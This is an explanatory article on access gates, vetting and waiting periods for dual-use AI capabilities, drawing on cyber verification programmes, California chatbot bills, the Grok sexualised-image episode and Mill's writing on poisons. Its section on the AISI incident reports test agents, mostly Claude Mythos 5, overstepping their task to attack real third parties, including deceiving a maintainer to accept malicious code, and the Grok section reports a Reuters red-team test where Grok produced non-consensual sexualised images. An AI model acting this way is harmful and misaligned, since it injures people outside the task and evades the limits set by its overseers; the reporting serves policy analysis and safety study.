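# Access gates and waiting periods for high-risk AI capabilities

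## What access gates and waiting periods are

An access gate is a condition that a person must meet before using an AI capability. The person might have to prove who they are, sign a statement of purpose, read a warning or wait. AI companies gate dual-use capabilities, which are useful for both protective and harmful purposes, and lawmakers have begun to require gates for a few others. A waiting period is any required delay between asking for access and getting it. The requester is the person or organisation that asks, the provider is the company that runs the model, and a third party is anyone else whom the use may affect.

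An independent security researcher who finds a possible flaw in open-source software might want an AI model to help her confirm that an attacker could exploit it. Claude, the model made by the AI company Anthropic, may block her because the same help would suit an intruder. To get access, she can apply to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which the company revised in October 2026. She needs a paid account. In an online portal, she chooses to apply as an individual, shows a physical government photo ID, describes her security work and accepts the programme's terms. She may also have to take a live selfie. Anthropic aims to answer within two days. If it approves her application, her access turns on automatically and Claude interrupts her work less often. Otherwise, she can apply again after seven days, ideally with better evidence.

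Her access has limits. Anthropic retains data from everyone it enrols, except a few exempt organisations, to monitor for misuse. No tier permits extortion, denial-of-service attacks or the mass destruction of data. She may look for bugs on her own behalf, but needs separate approval to do so for clients. She may confirm that a flaw is real, but developing exploits requires a higher tier that only organisations can join. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw her access if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

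### The parts of a gate

Her application involves nearly every element a gate can have: a delay of about two days, an identity check (the passport and the selfie), and limits on use once she is approved. Her account of her work is close to an attestation, which is a signed or ticked statement by the requester about purpose, consent or safeguards. An organisation applying for the same tier attests more formally that its staff sign in with more than a password and that it replaces its access keys at least every seven days.

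She barely encounters one part, mandated information, which means the facts, warnings or training that a requester must receive before use. The terms she accepts set rules but don't teach her about dangers. A clearer example comes from California, where companies that offer companion chatbots must tell users that the product may not suit some minors, according to *AB 1988* (2026), an analysis of a chatbot bill by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

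An identity check, such as a passport check, establishes who someone is but not what they intend, while an attestation states their intentions, but it is easy to lie on a form. The two work better together, because a false statement attached to a verified name can be used against the person who made it. Jeremy Bentham used the term "preappointed evidence" for records like these, made at the time of a transaction in case of later dispute or crime, and John Stuart Mill wanted sellers of poisons to keep them.

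Access gates can also protect accounts after their owners have passed the check. OpenAI, which runs a comparable programme called Daybreak, requires individual members to register a physical security key, a small device that must be present at sign-in. The key makes it harder for somebody else to steal an approved account, but it doesn't test the member's honesty.

### What separates a gate from other safeguards

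An access gate makes a model's answer depend on who is asking. Refusal training teaches a model to turn down certain requests no matter who makes them, so someone trying to break into a piece of software and the person who maintains it are both refused. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer that uses refusal training, identity checks, automatic filters on inputs and outputs, and account bans, and it treats each as a separate safeguard. This matters in practice because a cleverly worded prompt can get around refusal training without affecting the identity check. The safeguards also depend on each other. The hypothetical developer checks identities largely to make it hard for banned users to open new accounts.

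Real programmes combine access gates with refusals, and the gate mostly works by reducing refusals for approved users. OpenAI warns approved Daybreak members that they may still run into blocked requests and refusals, particularly where a request looks offensive or is too ambiguous to complete safely. In *Request Daybreak Access*, the form for organisations, OpenAI also tells applicants that it does not expect the identity and use-case checks to prevent all misuse.

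Removing a capability from the model is a much blunter measure. If a developer could build a drug-discovery model that was incapable of designing toxins, nobody could misuse it that way and no gate would be necessary, but a toxicologist with a good reason to ask would lose the capability too. Anderljung and Hazell, in *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, call this the misuse-use tradeoff. The closer a measure is to the underlying capability, the more legitimate use it tends to block along with the misuse. They prefer to address harm later where that works, for instance by having social media platforms detect pornographic deepfakes and stop them spreading, or by punishing the people who make them. They think restricting capabilities makes most sense when the harm would be especially serious, when later measures do little by themselves, or when the restriction can be narrowly targeted. A gate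 is an attempt at narrow targeting, since the capability stays in the model and the provider chooses who can use it.

That only works while the provider holds the model. Anyone can download an open-weight model's files and run it outside the provider's gate. Users can then remove its safeguards and may be able to restore abilities the developer removed. Anderljung and Hazell point out that nobody can undo the release if serious harm starts to appear.

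Licensing developers would act earlier than a gate, because a licence governs whether a company may build or release a model, while a gate governs who may use the model once it exists. The distinction is less clear in one case. Anderljung and Hazell suggest that cloud companies could check the identity of customers who rent computing hardware, which would be a gate where the developers themselves request access.

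### What a delay is for

"Waiting period" covers at least three different ideas, and much confusion follows from treating them as one.

A cooling-off period is a waiting period meant to let the requester reconsider. It mainly protects the requester, who may be acting in anger, despair or haste. It can also protect third parties, but only when the danger to them comes from a passing impulse, since someone who has planned a fraud for a month will still want to commit it after the wait.

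A vetting delay lasts as long as it takes to check the requester. The check protects third parties and the provider's reputation by keeping out people who should not have access. The wait itself has no benefit, so if Anthropic could verify the researcher's passport and work in ten seconds, it would have no reason to keep her waiting two days.

A preparation delay gives potential victims or defenders time to protect themselves. It applies whether or not the requester is honest. OpenAI uses a small version in its account security. A Daybreak member who loses every means of signing in can start recovery with a saved recovery key, but must then wait 48 hours for it to complete. This is probably because a thief might have the key, and two days gives the real owner a chance to notice. A delay that gives a software maker time to fix a flaw before a new tool can find it works the same way on a larger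 scale.

Waiting periods can be distinguished by what should end them. A vetting delay should end when the check is complete. A cooling-off period has to run its full length even for a trustworthy requester, because its effect comes from the passage of time. A preparation delay should end when the defenders are ready, so someone has to tell them to prepare.

Some waits serve none of these purposes. Anthropic aims to complete reviews for its higher Red Team tier in two weeks, but says they are taking longer because of high demand. Customers who reach its Mythos models through a cloud company wait about five more business days after approval for paperwork and set-up. Such delays are mostly queueing, although they can look like caution from outside, and anyone judging a gate should not count them as a safety benefit.

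### Waiting beforehand and withdrawing afterwards

In consumer law, "cooling-off" often refers instead to a right to cancel a purchase within a set number of days after making it. This works because the buyer can return the goods and the seller can return the money, which puts both sides back where they started.

Most of the harms that lead people to propose AI gates cannot be undone by returning the tool. If an intruder has used an exploit to copy a hospital's records, giving it up does not make the records private again. The sender of a fake nude image of a classmate may regret it, but that does not undo the harm to her once the image has spread around the school. A delay before access at least comes before the user has done any harm with the tool.

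The same limit applies when the provider withdraws access. OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process and removed access from the affected Daybreak accounts, whose users had to apply again. This stopped further use through those accounts but could not undo anything the users had already produced, and losing this access does not delete a member's existing chats. A ban may not even stop further use if the provider never established who the user was. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes an 18-year-old who killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026. OpenAI had banned her account eight months earlier over posts about gun violence, and learned after the shooting that she had opened another.

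Withdrawing access is more useful when harm builds up slowly. If a person has grown dependent on a chatbot over several months, they can stop using it, or someone can cut off their access. This prevents further harm but does not undo the harm already done.

### Four groups of capability

The capabilities that people propose to gate differ a good deal, and four groups cover most of the debate.

- **Cyber tools** find flaws in software, test whether an attacker could exploit them, and analyse or write malicious code. The defender and the attacker want much the same help, often in the same words.
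- **Biology tools** assist with designing or making biological agents and toxins. Anderljung and Hazell cite researchers who used a drug-discovery model to find more than 40,000 potential toxins, some of them predicted to be deadlier than the nerve agent VX. Here a gate can also stand outside the AI system, at the point where a design becomes a physical thing. Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) announces a law under which companies that make genetic material to order must verify their customers and check what they are sending out.
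- **Imitation of real people's images and voices** includes deepfakes, meaning realistic fabricated pictures, video or audio of someone. The person imitated is almost never the requester. California updated its likeness and impersonation laws on the same day as the gene-synthesis law, but those work mainly by giving victims and prosecutors something to act on afterwards.
- **Companion chatbots** are systems that respond in a humanlike way and can keep up a relationship over many conversations. Under California's definition a general-purpose assistant such as ChatGPT can count as one.

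Companion chatbots differ from the others because the person most exposed to harm is usually the user. The Assembly committee lists eleven cases of alleged chatbot-linked harm to users and seven of alleged harm to other people. Many of these allegations come from lawsuits, and the list can't be used to estimate rates, but it is enough to show that companion chatbots should not be classed only as a risk to their users.

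### Does any AI gate impose a true cooling-off period?

Companion chatbots would be the natural place for cooling-off periods in AI, and the nearest thing to one is a California bill on these chatbots. AB 1988, the Preventing AI User Self Endangerment Act, covers user statements that reasonably indicate an intent or desire to harm oneself or others. After the first such statement, the chatbot would warn the user and give the number of a crisis line. After a second within 72 hours, it would stop conversing. The stated purpose of this pause is "to disrupt the user's rumination", which is what a cooling-off period is meant to do.

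Unlike a waiting period, the pause comes in the middle of use, after something the user has typed, so a new user would start chatting without any wait. GovBuddy's *AB 1988* (2026), a bill tracker's copy of the text with its amendments, includes an earlier version in which the pause lasted a fixed 20 minutes. In the April 2026 version, the pause lasts until a human moderator has reviewed the conversation and decided what to do, such as lifting the pause, closing the account or alerting the authorities. The stated aim was still reflection, but the length now depended on a check, as in a vetting delay.

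CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology companies, opposed the bill unless its author amended it, arguing in part that such a prescriptive rule could keep providers from adapting their safety practices. The bill passed the Assembly but stalled in the Senate, where its author had cancelled three committee hearings in a row by 26 June 2026.

The chatbot rules that did become law do not rely on waiting periods. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) describes a September 2026 statute that limits how long minors may spend with chatbots but does not delay their access. California already required that minors be reminded at least every three hours to take a break, but they can ignore the reminder. *New York’s AI chatbot law could change how adults use AI, too* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that operators in New York will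 have to remove certain companion features or establish that the person seeking them is an adult. Any wait this identity check causes is for vetting. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, advises lawmakers against universal age checks, reliance on warning labels, bans for all minors and time limits. The list does not include a delay before first use, which suggests that even critics of regulation had no waiting period to argue against.

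As of December 2026, no AI provider or law appears to make people wait for access solely so that they can reconsider, though an obscure product or local rule may do so. The delays that clearly exist are for vetting or, less often, for preparation. The evidence for cooling-off periods in AI comes largely from other fields, where the people waiting wanted something quite different. Even the legislative findings in AB 1988 base the case for a pause on research into crisis counselling.

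## Working out who would be harmed

Gate designers need to know who would be harmed before they choose between a delay, a warning and an identity check. A delay may help a chatbot user who is thinking about suicide, because the person waiting is also the person in danger. It does much less for a woman whose colleague wants to make a humiliating picture of her, because the colleague is the one who waits.

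Four questions cover most of what they need:

1. Who may be hurt? The list should include people who never touch the tool, such as the patients whose records sit on a hospital's server, as well as the requester.
2. Does the requester intend the harm? A warning about the danger is wasted on someone who wants to cause it. If the harm would be an accident, training or technical limits may help, and checking the requester's honesty will do little.
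3. Can anyone identify the victim beforehand? If so, the provider may be able to ask or warn them. If the victims are whoever happens to run a piece of software, there may be nobody to ask.
4. Who could consent? This means the person whose agreement would make the risk acceptable, who is often someone other than the person filling in the form.

It is better to ask these questions about a particular use than about a whole capability. The same image editor can put a user's own face on a birthday card or make a fake nude image of a stranger, and the answers differ for the two uses. The table gives typical answers for the four groups of capabilities, and a designer would have to redo it for a real product.

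| Capability | Who may be hurt | Does the requester intend it? | Can anyone identify the victim beforehand? | Who could consent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber tools | Owners and users of the systems affected, and people whose data those systems hold | Attackers do; defenders may cause harm by accident | Sometimes: the owner of a named target, but rarely everyone who depends on it | The owner, for that system only |
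| Biology tools | Laboratory staff, including the requester, and potentially the general public | Rarely, but the harm could be very large; accidents are also possible | Laboratory staff, yes; the public, no | Staff, for the ordinary risks of their work; nobody for the public |
| Imitation of real people | The person imitated, and anyone the imitation deceives | Often, though some requesters regard it as a joke | The person imitated, usually; the people deceived, less often | The person imitated, if an adult; nobody on behalf of those deceived |
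| Companion chatbots | The user, and sometimes people around the user | Rarely | The user, yes; others mainly if the user mentions them | An adult user, for their own risk; a minor cannot fully consent |

The column on intent concerns the people who would cause the harm, and it is the easiest to get wrong. A designer may write "no" because most people who ask for cyber tools are probably honest, but a small number of attackers can account for most of the harm.

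### What a requester can agree to

Someone who knowingly accepts a risk gives up a complaint they would otherwise have. A climber who knew a route was dangerous can hardly blame her guide for letting her try it. But if she dislodges a rock and it hits a walker below, the walker can still complain, whatever the climber signed. Similarly, a security researcher can accept the risk that a test will ruin her own laptop, but she cannot accept on a hospital's behalf the risk that it will shut down the hospital's network.

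The two situations also differ in whether the person weighing the risk is the one who could be hurt. An adult who takes a risk for her own benefit stands to get both the benefit and the injury, and she is often well placed to decide whether the risk is worth taking. When the injury would fall on somebody else, the requester gets the benefit and has a reason to underestimate the danger.

A company can authorise a tester to attack its network because it owns the network, but its consent covers only what it has a right to risk. Parents can decide many things for a child, but they are supposed to decide in the child's interest, so a father cannot give valid permission for a fake nude of his daughter. A requester's promise to pay for any damage is not permission either, although it may compensate the victim afterwards if the requester has money and can be found.

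A more serious objection is that people impose risks on strangers all the time without asking. If drivers needed every pedestrian's consent, nobody could drive to work. Security research would become impossible too, since a published flaw affects everyone who runs the software. A gate therefore cannot demand individual consent for every small risk to a third party. But driving is acceptable because it is governed by public rules, including tests, speed limits and compulsory insurance, and because nearly everyone benefits from roads. The driver's own willingness to take the risk is irrelevant. If the case for giving a researcher a dangerous tool is weak on those grounds, her signed consent does not strengthen it. John Stuart Mill's harm principle, that people may be coerced only to prevent harm to others, relies on a similar distinction between oneself and other people.

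Sometimes the work can be done without putting third parties at risk. If the researcher tests a copy of the software on a machine with no connection to anything else, she is mostly risking her own time and equipment. A provider that can enforce this has less need to judge her character. Third parties are at risk again as soon as she tests a live system or publishes a working attack.

Even when the risk is to oneself, consent counts only if the person understands the risk, chooses freely and is old enough to decide. Companion chatbots raise doubts about all three conditions, most obviously age.

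### Companion chatbots and the user's own risk

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a company whose users chat with invented characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide that February. She alleged in federal court in Florida that he had become intensely attached to one of the characters and that the company had offered children an unsafe product. Character.AI asked the court to dismiss the case, but in May 2025 the judge allowed most of the claims to continue. Other families also sued, including some in Texas and Colorado. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle her case and several others, so no court decided the central factual question of whether the chatbot caused the death.

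According to the complaint, the person harmed was the user, and neither he nor anyone else intended it. The provider could identify him by his account and messages, though it might not have known his real age or name. The case for a gate is strongest on the question of consent. If he had ticked a box accepting the risk of emotional dependence, few people would consider that valid consent, because a 14-year-old cannot accept that risk for himself. A parent might be able to accept some of it for him, but only if the parent knows what the product does and how the child is using it.

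A warning helps users who can weigh it, while an age check establishes whether the provider can rely on a user's decision at all. Character.AI moved towards age checks in November 2025, when it ended open-ended chats for users under 18.

Users also bear the downsides of such a gate. A lonely teenager who found the conversations helpful loses them, and so does an adult whom the company wrongly classes as a child. These losses matter, but both they and the harm the gate is meant to prevent affect users, so the question is what would be good for users. If the danger is to somebody else, the user's loss has to be weighed against an injury to a person who gets nothing from the tool.

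### The women in the Grok images

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, with a public account on X, the social network that xAI owns. In late December 2025, X users began asking the account to edit photographs of real people to remove their clothes, put them in bikinis or change their poses. Grok posted the results publicly. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, counted more than 4.4 million images from the account between 31 December and 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before.

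They estimated that at least 1.8 million of these were sexualised images of women. They ran two AI models over 525,000 of the images, one to find women and one to judge whether the picture was sexual, and checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign and research group, estimated just over three million sexualised images from a random sample of 20,000. Its total is higher partly because it included men and children. It found 101 sexualised images of children in the sample, which would mean more than 23,000 overall. An earlier count, AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), found people in minimal clothing in 53% of over 20,000 images, and 81% of those people appeared to be women.

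All three counts classify finished pictures, so none can show how many of the people pictured had agreed. Some users may have edited photographs of themselves, and the Center's definition included ordinary swimwear. But many of the people pictured almost certainly had not agreed. Conger and colleagues quote a woman who replied to a picture of herself, "I didn’t give you my permission".

She was the person the four questions are meant to identify. Her face was in the request, so she was identifiable before the image existed, even if the provider didn't know her name. Only she could have consented. Yet X's first restriction, adopted on 8 January, depended entirely on the requester. It limited image generation through Grok's X account to users who paid for premium features.

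The limit significantly reduced the number of images, according to Conger and colleagues. It excluded everyone who wasn't willing to pay, and the remaining users were easier to trace because, as Holyrood pointed out, subscribers had given the company their names and payment details. Both plausibly contributed to the fall, though the fall alone doesn't show how much each contributed. It benefited women who would otherwise have been depicted. But a subscriber could still make the same picture of the same woman, and Quartz reported that Grok's standalone app still created images without a subscription.

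Officials objected for roughly this reason. A spokesperson for the British prime minister said the change merely made creating unlawful images "a premium service" (Malay Mail, 2026). A European Commission spokesman said the Commission's concern was the same whether or not the user had paid.

About a week later X went further and said it had stopped the Grok account from editing real people into revealing clothing. LexisNexis carried its statement that this applied to all users, "including paid subscribers". This was closer to a refusal than a gate, because it applied regardless of who was asking. It addressed the harm better but was incomplete. Conger and colleagues found that the account largely ignored requests for bikinis but still produced leotards and one-piece swimsuits, and that Grok's app and website continued to generate sexual images in private.

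The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent* describes a Reuters test of what Grok would still produce. Nine reporters uploaded photographs of themselves and one another, all clothed, in two rounds on 14–16 and 27–28 January. They invented scenarios in which the person shown was a friend, colleague or stranger who had not consented, and asked for sexually provocative or humiliating versions. In the first round, Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts. In 31 of those 45 cases the reporters had warned that the person was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 they had said they would use the images to degrade the person. In the second round, Grok complied with 29 of 43 prompts. Reuters could not tell whether the lower rate came from a change to the system or from chance.

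These were small batches of prompts that reporters had written to find failures, so the rates don't describe ordinary use. Reuters also didn't ask for full nudity or explicit sex acts. But the same or nearly the same prompts got no images from ChatGPT, Gemini or Llama, which makes it hard to argue that refusing them was technically too difficult. The reporters also told Grok that the person shown had not consented, and it usually made the picture anyway. Adding a "Does this person consent?" box would therefore achieve nothing unless a "no" stopped the request. Even then, a dishonest user would tick "yes", and checking with the person shown is harder than asking the user.

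Regulators mostly treated the company as responsible for what its users could do to other people. On 16 January, California's attorney general ordered X and Grok to stop generating non-consensual explicit images, and 35 state attorneys general wrote to ask xAI how it would prevent them. The European Commission and Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened investigations. In September 2026, Ofcom (2026) warned technology firms that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes.

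### A test in which nobody intended harm

In the Grok case, many requesters knew what they were doing to someone else. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, unintentionally endangered strangers.

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a test of how well several models could solve a security challenge on a simulated network. In 10 of 122 runs, an AI agent went beyond the task and acted against real people and organisations on the internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used deception to press a maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused. AISI stopped the runs within about an hour of noticing, and its investigation found no resulting real-world harm.

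Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says the actions, which occurred in nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5, affected real people and organisations. At the least, volunteers had to deal with a hostile submission that nobody had asked them to review.

AISI would probably pass an identity check as easily as any requester. The developers trusted it enough to let it switch off their filters against cyber misuse. If it had signed a statement that it would attack only a simulated network, the statement would have been sincere, so vetting could not have revealed a bad intention. No one could have warned the maintainer or asked for consent beforehand, because the agent chose its target during the run.

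The test conditions were unusual, which limits what can be concluded from the case. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and had not told the agent to leave real people alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the challenge appear impossible to solve within the rules. AISI says the mistake doesn't fully explain the behaviour, because the agent sometimes did the same when it had everything it needed. The test doesn't estimate how often an ordinary customer's agent would do this. It is more relevant to customers in the higher tiers of a cyber programme, whose models run with fewer blocks than the public version.

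Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four other incidents in which Claude models got into real third-party systems during tests. In these four, the models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error made this false. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as severe. Known incidents are therefore rare, at least in Anthropic's records, but in all of them the people at risk were outside the test.

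Telling the agent about those outsiders can work when the danger comes from ignorance, but ignorance does not seem to have been the whole problem here. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the situation in simulations to find out why the model had behaved as it did. It frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies.

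Reviewers at a gate therefore have to ask both whether the requester intends the harm and whether the tool could cause it even if the requester doesn't. If it could, approval has to come with limits on what the tool can reach and with someone watching what it does. AISI drew a similar lesson for its own tests. It now intends to justify each grant of internet access and is adding monitoring that can block an action as it happens.

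### When one use endangers both the user and others

Many real cases involve risk to both the user and other people. Two Texas families sued Character.AI in December 2024, alleging that a 17-year-old boy had begun to harm himself after using the service. They also alleged that, when he complained about limits on his screen time, a chatbot expressed sympathy with children who kill their parents. If the allegations are true, the same conversations put both the boy and his parents at risk.

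The simplest way to handle a mixed case is to give each potential victim a separate row and answer the four questions for each row. The user's consent, if valid, removes only the user's row. An adult hobbyist who wants help with a biological experiment at home may accept the risk of infecting himself, but his neighbours' row remains, and the gate must still protect them adequately.

Separate rows also make it easier to see when one measure is meant to address two different harms. California's AB 1988 would have applied the same pause to chatbot users who expressed an intent to harm themselves or others. The pause at least gives users in the first group, who are themselves at risk, time to reflect. With the second group, somebody may also need to warn the potential victim. Evidence that a pause helps people in a suicidal crisis also doesn't show that it prevents assaults.

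The measures can also conflict. Reporting threats to the police may protect other people, but if users learn that the provider reports what they type, some may stop mentioning suicidal thoughts, and the provider loses its chance to direct them to help. Neither group's interest automatically takes priority, so a designer should count both the benefit to one group and the harm to the other. A large and specific threat to someone else is a strong reason to report, much stronger than an ambiguous remark by a distressed user.

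A case can have bad consequences for the requester without being mixed in this sense. In Britain, someone who makes a non-consensual sexual image may face prosecution. A warning screen could mention this, which might deter some people. But the reason for preventing the image is to protect the person in it, and the requester's legal trouble results from wronging her.

### When "user safety" means somebody else's

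Companies and regulators often describe measures like these as keeping users safe. When X limited photo editing to paying subscribers, it called the limit an "extra layer of protection" without saying for whom. If the limit protected anyone, it protected the people whose photographs fewer users could now alter, not the subscribers. Some of those people may never have had an account on X.

The wording of the law encourages the habit. Holyrood reported that when the Grok images first spread, Ofcom asked X and xAI what they had done to meet their legal duties "to protect users in the UK". Ofcom says its job under the Online Safety Act is to make services "safer for the people who use them". That phrase leaves out people who don't use the service, although in practice Ofcom's action on intimate images helps them too.

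This matters beyond press releases because designers choose measures to suit the person they have in mind. If that person is the user, it seems natural to display a warning, ask the user to accept the risk and then let them through. But if the user wants to make a fake nude of a classmate, the classmate bears the risk and hasn't been asked. The provider may then judge the gate by customer complaints and surveys, but customers can be satisfied while a great deal of harm is done to people who have no account through which to complain.

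Designers can check the reason for a gate by writing one sentence on who would be hurt, and how, if it were removed. For an age limit on companion chatbots, the answer will probably be young users, so "user safety" is a fair description. For an identity check on a tool that finds software flaws, it will be the people who rely on the software. If the designers can name only the provider, which might face bad publicity or a lawsuit, they have a business reason for the gate but still need a safety reason.

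The wrong label also distorts the argument about whether a gate is justified. If the sponsors of an identity check for cyber tools say that it protects adult users from themselves, critics can dismiss it as nannying, and the sponsors must then defend a claim they never needed to make.

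## Choosing a justification and answering the charge of paternalism

Paternalism means interfering with people against their will for their own good. Whether an access gate is paternalistic depends on whom it protects. An adult can fairly complain of paternalism if a company stops him from talking to a chatbot because it might make him lonelier, but not if it stops him from making a fake nude of his neighbour, because then the company is protecting the neighbour. John Stuart Mill examined this distinction in the final chapter of *On Liberty* (1859), where he asked what a government may do about the sale of poisons.

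### Mill on the sale of poisons

Mill's harm principle holds that society may coerce people only to prevent harm to others. If someone's conduct affects nobody else, other people may advise him, try to persuade him or avoid him. Mill adds that harm to others doesn't always justify interference. Someone who wins a post through a competitive examination leaves the other candidates worse off, but nobody should stop her. So even a restriction that prevents harm to others needs a further argument in its favour.

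Poisons were dual-use goods in Mill's day. He thought the government could ban them if people bought them only to commit murder. But people also wanted them for innocent and useful purposes, and any restriction would affect those buyers too. He therefore considered the danger of a buyer being harmed by accident separately from the danger of a buyer poisoning someone else on purpose.

Mill's example of preventing an accident is a man about to step onto a bridge that officials know to be unsafe. If there is no time to warn him, a bystander may seize him and turn him back. This doesn't really infringe his liberty, because liberty means doing what one wants and "he does not desire to fall into the river". But if the collapse is possible rather than certain, only the man himself can judge whether his reason for crossing is worth the risk, so the bystander should warn him and let him go. Mill made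 exceptions for children, people who are delirious, and anyone too excited or absorbed to think properly.

The same reasoning supports a warning label. The law can require the seller to label the bottle, because any buyer would want to know that the contents are poisonous, and he can still do as he likes after reading the label. The label does not prevent murder, because a murderer already knows the bottle contains poison and buys it for that reason.

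To guard against murder by poison, Mill proposed a sales register, his main example of what Bentham called "preappointed evidence." The seller would ask what the buyer wanted the poison for and record the answer, along with the exact time of the sale, the buyer's name and address, and the quality and quantity sold. A buyer without a prescription might also have to bring a witness. Mill compared these formalities to the signatures and witnesses that the law requires for a contract, which provide evidence if anyone later disputes it. The register would take an honest buyer only a few minutes and make it much harder for a poisoner to escape detection.

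Mill rejected requiring a doctor's certificate for every purchase of poison because it would make poison always expensive, and sometimes impossible, to get for legitimate uses. A doctor can also refuse a certificate, whereas under the register Mill recommended, the seller writes down the buyer's purpose but has no duty to judge it. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program is closer to the certificate than to the register, because its reviewers can turn a researcher down.

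Mill accepted heavier restrictions on people who had already done harm. He thought the law should normally leave drunkenness alone, but that a man once convicted of violence while drunk could be penalized simply for getting drunk again. A provider that bans someone for using its model to attack others can give a similar reason, because the ban restricts only that person and responds to his own conduct.

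### How far the register carries over to AI

An AI provider can keep a much better register than a Victorian chemist could. The chemist wrote down what the buyer said and never saw what happened to the poison, while a provider can record the user's requests and the model's answers as well as the name. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) suggests logging what each user of a drug-discovery model produced. Police could use the log to find a culprit after an attack, and perhaps to stop an attack still being prepared. Mill would probably have approved of the second use, since he thought that anyone who sees a person evidently preparing a crime may step in to prevent it.

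But the register works mainly through fear of being caught. The poisoner Mill had in mind presumably lived near the victim and hoped to go on living there. A schoolboy who wants to make a fake nude of a classmate is in much the same position, and may well decide against it if he knows the provider has his real name. The record is little deterrent to an attacker who expects to die, a hacker whose own government employs him and won't hand him over, or a fraudster who signed up with a stolen passport.

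The register also can't undo harm, though it may help convict a poisoner. Society might tolerate that limitation when each crime has one or two victims and the prospect of prison discourages most would-be murderers. But if someone used an AI model to help create a pathogen that killed thousands of people, even a thorough record of their requests would do little to make up for the deaths. Where a single misuse could do that much damage, a provider needs to check people before giving them access, which means something more like the doctor's certificate.

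Mill objected to the certificate because it would heavily burden honest buyers. In 1859 many ordinary households wanted poison, if only to kill rats, and all of them would have had to see a doctor first. Far fewer people need help designing toxins, and many of them work for laboratories that can vouch for them. A check on that help would inconvenience fewer honest people, and there is much more harm to prevent, so Mill's reasoning could support the kind of check he opposed for arsenic. This extends his argument, though, and he may not have agreed.

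AI registers can also burden honest users in a way the chemist's register did not. The chemist recorded a few facts about each sale, while a provider's logs might contain months of a person's medical questions or a company's unpublished code. Mill thought his register would hardly get in an honest buyer's way, but providers can't assume the same about a record of everything someone types. Some people with good reasons for wanting a tool will go without it if a stranger may later read what they wrote.

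### Soft and hard paternalism

The register deals with crimes against others. When the danger is to the user, the argument returns to the man on the bridge, and philosophers disagree about what to do if he understands the risk and still wants to cross. Gerald Dworkin's entry *Paternalism* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses a variation on Mill's example to explain the two main positions. Suppose the man speaks only Japanese and the bystander cannot make himself understood. A soft paternalist would hold him back by force for long enough to find out whether he knows the bridge is unsafe. On this view, if he does know, the bystander must let him go, even if he means to kill himself. A hard paternalist thinks it is at least sometimes right to keep holding him.

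Soft paternalism therefore gives a clear justification for some temporary stops. A stop is acceptable because nobody knows whether the person's choice is informed and voluntary, and it has to end once somebody finds out. A cooling-off period for an AI tool would need to meet the same condition. If an informed adult still wants the tool after the wait, the soft paternalist has no further reason to refuse.

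It can be hard to tell whether a choice is voluntary. In *Harm to Self*, the philosopher Joel Feinberg (1986), who defended soft paternalism, approached the problem through conversations between a doctor and a patient, Mr Roe, who wants a harmful drug. In one of the cases he considers easier, Roe knows that the drug may hurt him but thinks the pleasure is worth it. If the risk resembles that of smoking, which may cause disease after twenty or thirty years, Feinberg would let him have it. In another case, Roe says he wants the drug because it will harm him. That request is odd enough to justify checking whether he is ill, but it doesn't prove that he is. If the doctor finds no other sign of illness and nobody else's interests are at stake, Roe's choice stands.

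The case is hardest when Roe insists that the doctor has the facts wrong. Feinberg would stop him if the danger is practically certain, just as he would stop someone from sprinkling arsenic on his food thinking it was salt. He would not stop a distinguished biochemist whose own experiments suggested that the drug was safe, because a competent adult is entitled to decide for himself, even wrongly, on a question that science hasn't settled. Researchers still disagree about many of the effects of companion chatbots on adults, so a user who doubts that a chatbot will make him dependent is more like the biochemist than like the man with the arsenic.

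Feinberg also separated ignorance from poor judgement. He suggested that instead of making motorcyclists wear helmets, states could require a safety course with films of crashes, interviews with victims and a written test. Some riders would pass the test and still ride without a helmet, a few because they love danger and others because they can't be bothered. Feinberg thought the state should accept this, since people can be "quite voluntarily unreasonable". A provider that trains its users and then turns away those who still want to take the risk has moved from soft to hard paternalism.

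Feinberg's view requires the gate to open for an adult who knows that a companion chatbot isn't a person, has read about dependence, and prefers its company to dating. If he types that he wants to die, there is good reason to doubt that he is able to reflect, which supports a pause like the one in California's AB 1988. If he then turned out to be calm and well informed, and a moderator still closed his account to protect him, that would be hard paternalism. For a 14-year-old, the presumption favors protection. Mill excluded children from his rule against forcible prevention, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to him the view that the burden of proof is on whoever wants to leave a child unprotected.

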